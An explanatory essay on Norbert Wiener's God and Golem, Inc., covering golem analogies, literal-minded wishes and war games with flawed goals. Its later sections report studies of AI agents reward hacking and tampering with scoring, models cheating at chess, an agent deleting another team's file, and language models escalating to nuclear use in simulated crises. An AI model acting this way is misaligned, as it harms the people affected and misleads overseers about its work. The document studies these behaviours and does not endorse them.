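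The analogy is much weaker as an account of creation. Wiener says that an operative image can replace the original in its action, but no believer thinks that people can replace God. The black box is also unlike a creator because it only supplies the pattern. The engineer who designed the white boxes and wired everything together is more like one, but even the engineer started with parts, whereas in the usual Christian and Jewish teaching God made the world from nothing. Braiterman reads the book as describing a chain in which God makes people and people make machines that make other machines, "all in the image of God". The machines would be in God's image only if each copy kept whatever made the one before it resemble God, and Wiener never says what that is.

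Collet (2008) also objects to the middle comparison in a French conference paper, *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*. When Wiener writes that man makes man in his own image, Collet argues, he forgets that this normally takes a man and a woman. A child mixes the genes of two parents and is a copy of neither, so Wiener's machine reproduces more like a dividing bacterium than a human couple.

The psychologist Neville Moray reviewed the book in 1967 for the Dominican journal *New Blackfriars*. He expected many readers to find Wiener's God only distantly connected with the God of Christian theologians, but he blamed this largely on the theologians, for not writing in language that people in other fields could follow. That is generous to Wiener, because creation from nothing is not an especially obscure doctrine, and his machines have no counterpart to it.

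Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, made the comparison in a lighter tone. On 17 June 1965 he spoke at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, which he had persuaded its builder to name Golem Aleph, or Golem number one. According to the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, he credited von Neumann and Wiener with contributing more than anyone else to "the magic that has produced the modern Golem". His main parallel, according to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot*, was that Jewish mystics made their golem by combining the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while the computer needed only two symbols, 0 and 1. "This is progress", he said. The parallel is close to Wiener's idea that a message can generate a machine.

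Scholem also drew on a darker mystical text, which Collet retells. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "The Lord God is truth" written on his face. The man scrapes off one letter with a knife, changing "truth" to "dead". He explains that God made the two of them in His image, but now that they have made a man, people will say that there is no God in the world except these two. Jeremiah and his son unmake him by writing the alphabet backwards. The man was warning them that being able to make a man doesn't show that the maker had no maker, and neither does a machine's ability to copy another machine.

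## Wishes granted to the letter, from the monkey's paw to atomic war

Wiener thought the old sin of sorcery had a modern form, and he used the Black Mass to explain the sin. An orthodox Christian and a sorcerer both believe that a priest can turn bread into the body of Christ, and that the consecrated bread can work further miracles. In Wiener's account, the sorcerer sins by using this power, which is good in itself, for his own advantage. Wiener linked this to simony, the buying and selling of church offices and spiritual powers, which is named after Simon Magus, who offered the apostles money for their powers. Wiener could imagine Simon's puzzlement when Saint Peter refused what Simon considered an honorable bargain, because Wiener had seen industrialists react the same way when an inventor declined to sell.

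Wiener thought people commit this sin today when they use automation "to further personal profit or let loose the apocalyptic terrors of nuclear warfare". He believed the charge held whether or not one believes in God. But the comparison is weaker without God, because the Church condemns simony on the ground that God gave the power for a particular purpose. Nobody gave engineers automation on such terms, so Wiener needs another way to tell which uses are base. Atomic war is easy to judge, but personal profit is harder, because the charge taken literally would cover a baker who buys an automatic oven.

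Wiener objected to a type of engineer or manager he called the gadget worshiper, not to building automatic machines or being curious about them. He expected to find gadget worshipers under communism as well as capitalism. Such a person is impatient with human unreliability and surrounds himself with meek subordinates. A machine suits him even better, because it never talks back or gives him even "a questioning glance" when his plans are morally doubtful.

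The gadget worshiper also wants to shift blame onto the machine. Wiener compared him to castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and to Adolf Eichmann, who pleaded at his trial that he had followed orders. Wiener predicted that the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way. He admitted that this motive is hard to prove in a particular case. It also fits awkwardly with the first motive, the wish for a servant to command, because the worshiper wants the machine to be an authority when he has to answer for the results.

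### Three tales of magic

Wiener backed up the charge of sorcery with three stories in which magic endangers the people who meddle with it. In a tale from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a jinni, who decided during his long imprisonment to kill whoever let him out. The fisherman tricks him into climbing back in to show how he fitted, then closes the lid. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water. He can't recall the words that stop it, and he is close to drowning when his master returns.

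The third story is W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". A soldier back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there. The company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear a knock at the door, realize that it is his ghost, and use the last wish to send it away.

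According to Wiener, the danger in all these tales is that magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Only the monkey's paw clearly fits this description. The fisherman doesn't ask the jinni for anything, and he is in danger because the jinni is hostile. The broom does take its order literally, but the boy sees the water overflowing and knows what he wants instead. He just can't stop the broom. In Goethe's poem he splits it with an axe, and then both halves fetch water.

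The paw also punishes people for wishing, rather than just taking their wishes literally. A family can get £200 in many harmless ways, and something indifferent to the son would have no reason to pick the one that killed him. The soldier says that a holy man made the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so the punishment was deliberate. An indifferent machine does this kind of damage only as a side effect of the easiest or best way to reach its goal.

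### The war game

A machine that plays to win will ignore everything except winning under the game's rules. Wiener argued that if its makers give it a war game with a conventional definition of victory that leaves out survival, it will pursue that victory even if this exterminates its own side. The machine doesn't need a will of its own to do this, so Samuel's objection that machines have no will does not remove the danger.

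Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war game scores each plan by the percentage of enemy cities destroyed minus the percentage of one's own.

| Plan | Enemy cities lost | Own cities lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out attack | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Limited defense | 5% | 0% | 5 |

The machine chooses the all-out attack. Ruling out any plan that would lose more than, say, 20% of one's own cities would prevent this only if the designers knew how many cities each plan would lose. If they guess 15% for the all-out attack instead of 80%, the plan passes the test and its score rises to 75.

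Wiener expected such guesses to be bad because the only real experts in any kind of war are people who have fought in one like it, and nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. In his 1960 article, he also wrote that by the time anyone had enough experience to program the machine properly, humanity would probably be dead. The weapons would also have changed too much for the experience to be relevant. In the book, he argued that the guesses would err on the optimistic side. People who predicted little secondary damage could call themselves patriots, while admirals, generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if atomic war made no sense. He offered no evidence that these incentives had distorted actual estimates, but they are a reason to check the estimates for excessive optimism.

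Feedback usually lets people discover a badly stated goal before it does much harm. Wiener feared machines whose feedback would stay internal, so that nobody could inspect it until the end. In the 1960 article's peaceful example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, and an enormous stock of unsold bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

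An off switch isn't enough to prevent this, because the operator of a fast machine may lack the information that would tell him when to stop it. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his body.

Some engineers hoped to avoid an accidental war with failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump that is going to break down should empty itself of water rather than explode. Wiener thought the technique was legitimate against a danger engineers already understand, but of very little value against one nobody has recognized.

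This is a little too strong, because a rule that no missile may launch without a human order guards against many faults that nobody has thought of. But the rule is safe only if not launching is safe, and nuclear planners generally also want their missiles to launch without fail if the country is attacked. A device that blocks launches when in doubt makes an accidental launch less likely, but it also makes the missiles more likely to stay grounded during a real attack.

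The weakest part of Wiener's case was his evidence that anyone planned to let a learning machine choose the moment to attack. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, though, duty officers had to approve the launch, and the system did not learn.

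### The article and the interview

The best-known statement of Wiener's argument comes from the 1960 article, in which he discussed machines that act too fast for people to interfere. He wrote that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *God and Golem, Inc.* reuses the article's three tales in its chapter on sorcery but does not include this sentence. The main problem also changes from the machine's speed in the article to the wording of the wish in the book.

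U.S. News & World Report published an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, on 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. In it, he said that an automaton may grant a request, as magic was supposed to, but "it won't tell you what to ask for". He also warned that a computer given the wrong criterion could win a war "technically" while destroying everything.

In the same interview, Wiener agreed that it was necessary to use computers for military decisions. He wanted them to work out what would happen if somebody pushed the button in many different circumstances, and above all to show people when not to push it, rather than when to push it. This would leave the decision with a person, but it wouldn't get around the lack of experts, because a machine that predicts the results of an atomic war has no more experience to draw on than a machine that fights one.

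### A human judge

Wiener's remedy was to keep people in the learning process as judges. "Render unto man the things which are man's", he wrote, and unto the computer the things which are the computer's. Computers were faster and more accurate, but people were better at handling vague ideas, such as what it means to do a job well.

His main example was translation, which both the United States and Russia wanted to automate because they had too few translators to keep up with each other's writings. A translation succeeds if it gives its readers the same impression that the original gives people who know the language. Wiener suggested a rough test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second translates it back, and someone checks whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original.

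He thought a good pair of machines would have to pass this test, but that passing might not be enough. For example, the first machine might translate "bank", in a text about money, as *bred*, the Danish word for a riverbank. The second machine would correctly turn *bred* back into "bank", so the pair would reproduce the original English even though the Danish was nonsense.

Wiener therefore wanted an expert translator to train the machine with exercises, as a schoolteacher trains pupils. The machine might eventually need only an occasional refresher course, but the office would still need a linguist whose judgment people could trust. The expert could also step in earlier, choosing from many grammatical versions of each sentence that the machine produced. Wiener thought this was the best anyone could hope for from mechanical translation. He was too pessimistic, since people now read machine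 translations every day without an expert in between. But he was right that a set of rules would not be enough. Modern translation programs learned mainly from huge numbers of texts that people had already translated.

Developers of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, use a method closer to Wiener's schoolteacher. During training, they reward a model for answers that human raters judge helpful, harmless and honest (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). But developers often train a second program to predict the raters' verdicts and use its predictions as the reward. The criterion is then again a formal version of what people want, and the model can learn to exploit errors in it. Raters may also lack the expertise of Wiener's judge and prefer an answer that only looks right.

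Wiener applied the same remedy to medicine "with equal or even greater force". He thought a machine could pick out facts for a doctor to use, but saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis alone. He predicted that a "closed, permanent policy" of letting machines do so would sooner or later cause many deaths.

Part of this depends on how good the machine is. If it diagnosed more accurately than the doctor, a doctor who overruled it whenever they disagreed would make more mistakes than the machine alone. But Wiener also thought people must keep revising what they ask of machines as knowledge and circumstances change, so even a machine that outdid doctors at first could become dangerous if nobody revised it.

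### Do today's machines take wishes literally?

Current language models are much better than the monkey's paw at working out what somebody means. If a person asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, it doesn't return a blank page, even though that would satisfy the literal request. The models learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people seldom spell out everything they want. Companies also aim for this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how its models should behave, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The document describes what the company wants, but it isn't evidence of what its models do.

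Tests of reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without properly doing it, provide better evidence on behavior. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst of the 20 models was another of Google's, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. Wiener was right that learning machines can behave this way, but how often they do varies widely, even between models from one company.

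One of Faisal's examples is close to the monkey's paw. Someone asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and the agent deleted a large file another team was still using. The person hadn't mentioned the other team's work in the request, just as the father hadn't mentioned his son in his wish.

Wiener's description fits other kinds of cheating less well. An agent that tampers with the scoring hasn't done what the user asked, even literally. It has done what earned a high score, which may have been what the developers rewarded in training. In 2025 TIME reported on a Palisade Research study in which AI models cheated at chess. Wiener had expected a game-playing machine to pursue only "victory according to the rules", but these models broke the rules to win.

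The wording of a task also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A badly chosen criterion can lead to cheating, as Wiener feared, but two-thirds of the agents in the first round did the job honestly even though the tests would have let them cheat.

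### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne came close to building Wiener's war game. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

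The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

The experiment doesn't establish that the models were pursuing victory on points, although their behavior looks like it. Payne notes that the code never spelled out the states' ultimate goal. The instructions also gave each model the personality of a Cold War leader and, in some games, included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The models may have been following the roles they were given rather than maximizing territory.

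GPT-5.2's results bear on Wiener's remedy. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had taught the model restraint, which it abandoned when it faced certain defeat, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, human judges can teach a machine caution that fails under the kind of pressure a real crisis would bring.

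Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much less alarming results from a different design. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios involving real countries and asked them each time to choose one of five levels of force, with no opponent and no score. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers threatened or used nuclear weapons, and no model chose actual use more than 1.9% of the time.

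Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average and gave the two sides 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each choice carried an independent 1.9% risk, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.981³², or about 46%. That is only half the rate Payne found, so the contest itself, the scoring or the choice of models probably mattered too.

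Jensen and colleagues also asked the models every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On this evidence, a model would not be the subordinate "dependable in his action" that Wiener's gadget worshiper wanted.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. An official who ordered a nuclear strike on a model's advice would be keeping the governments' promise, and could still tell himself, as Wiener predicted, that the machine was responsible.
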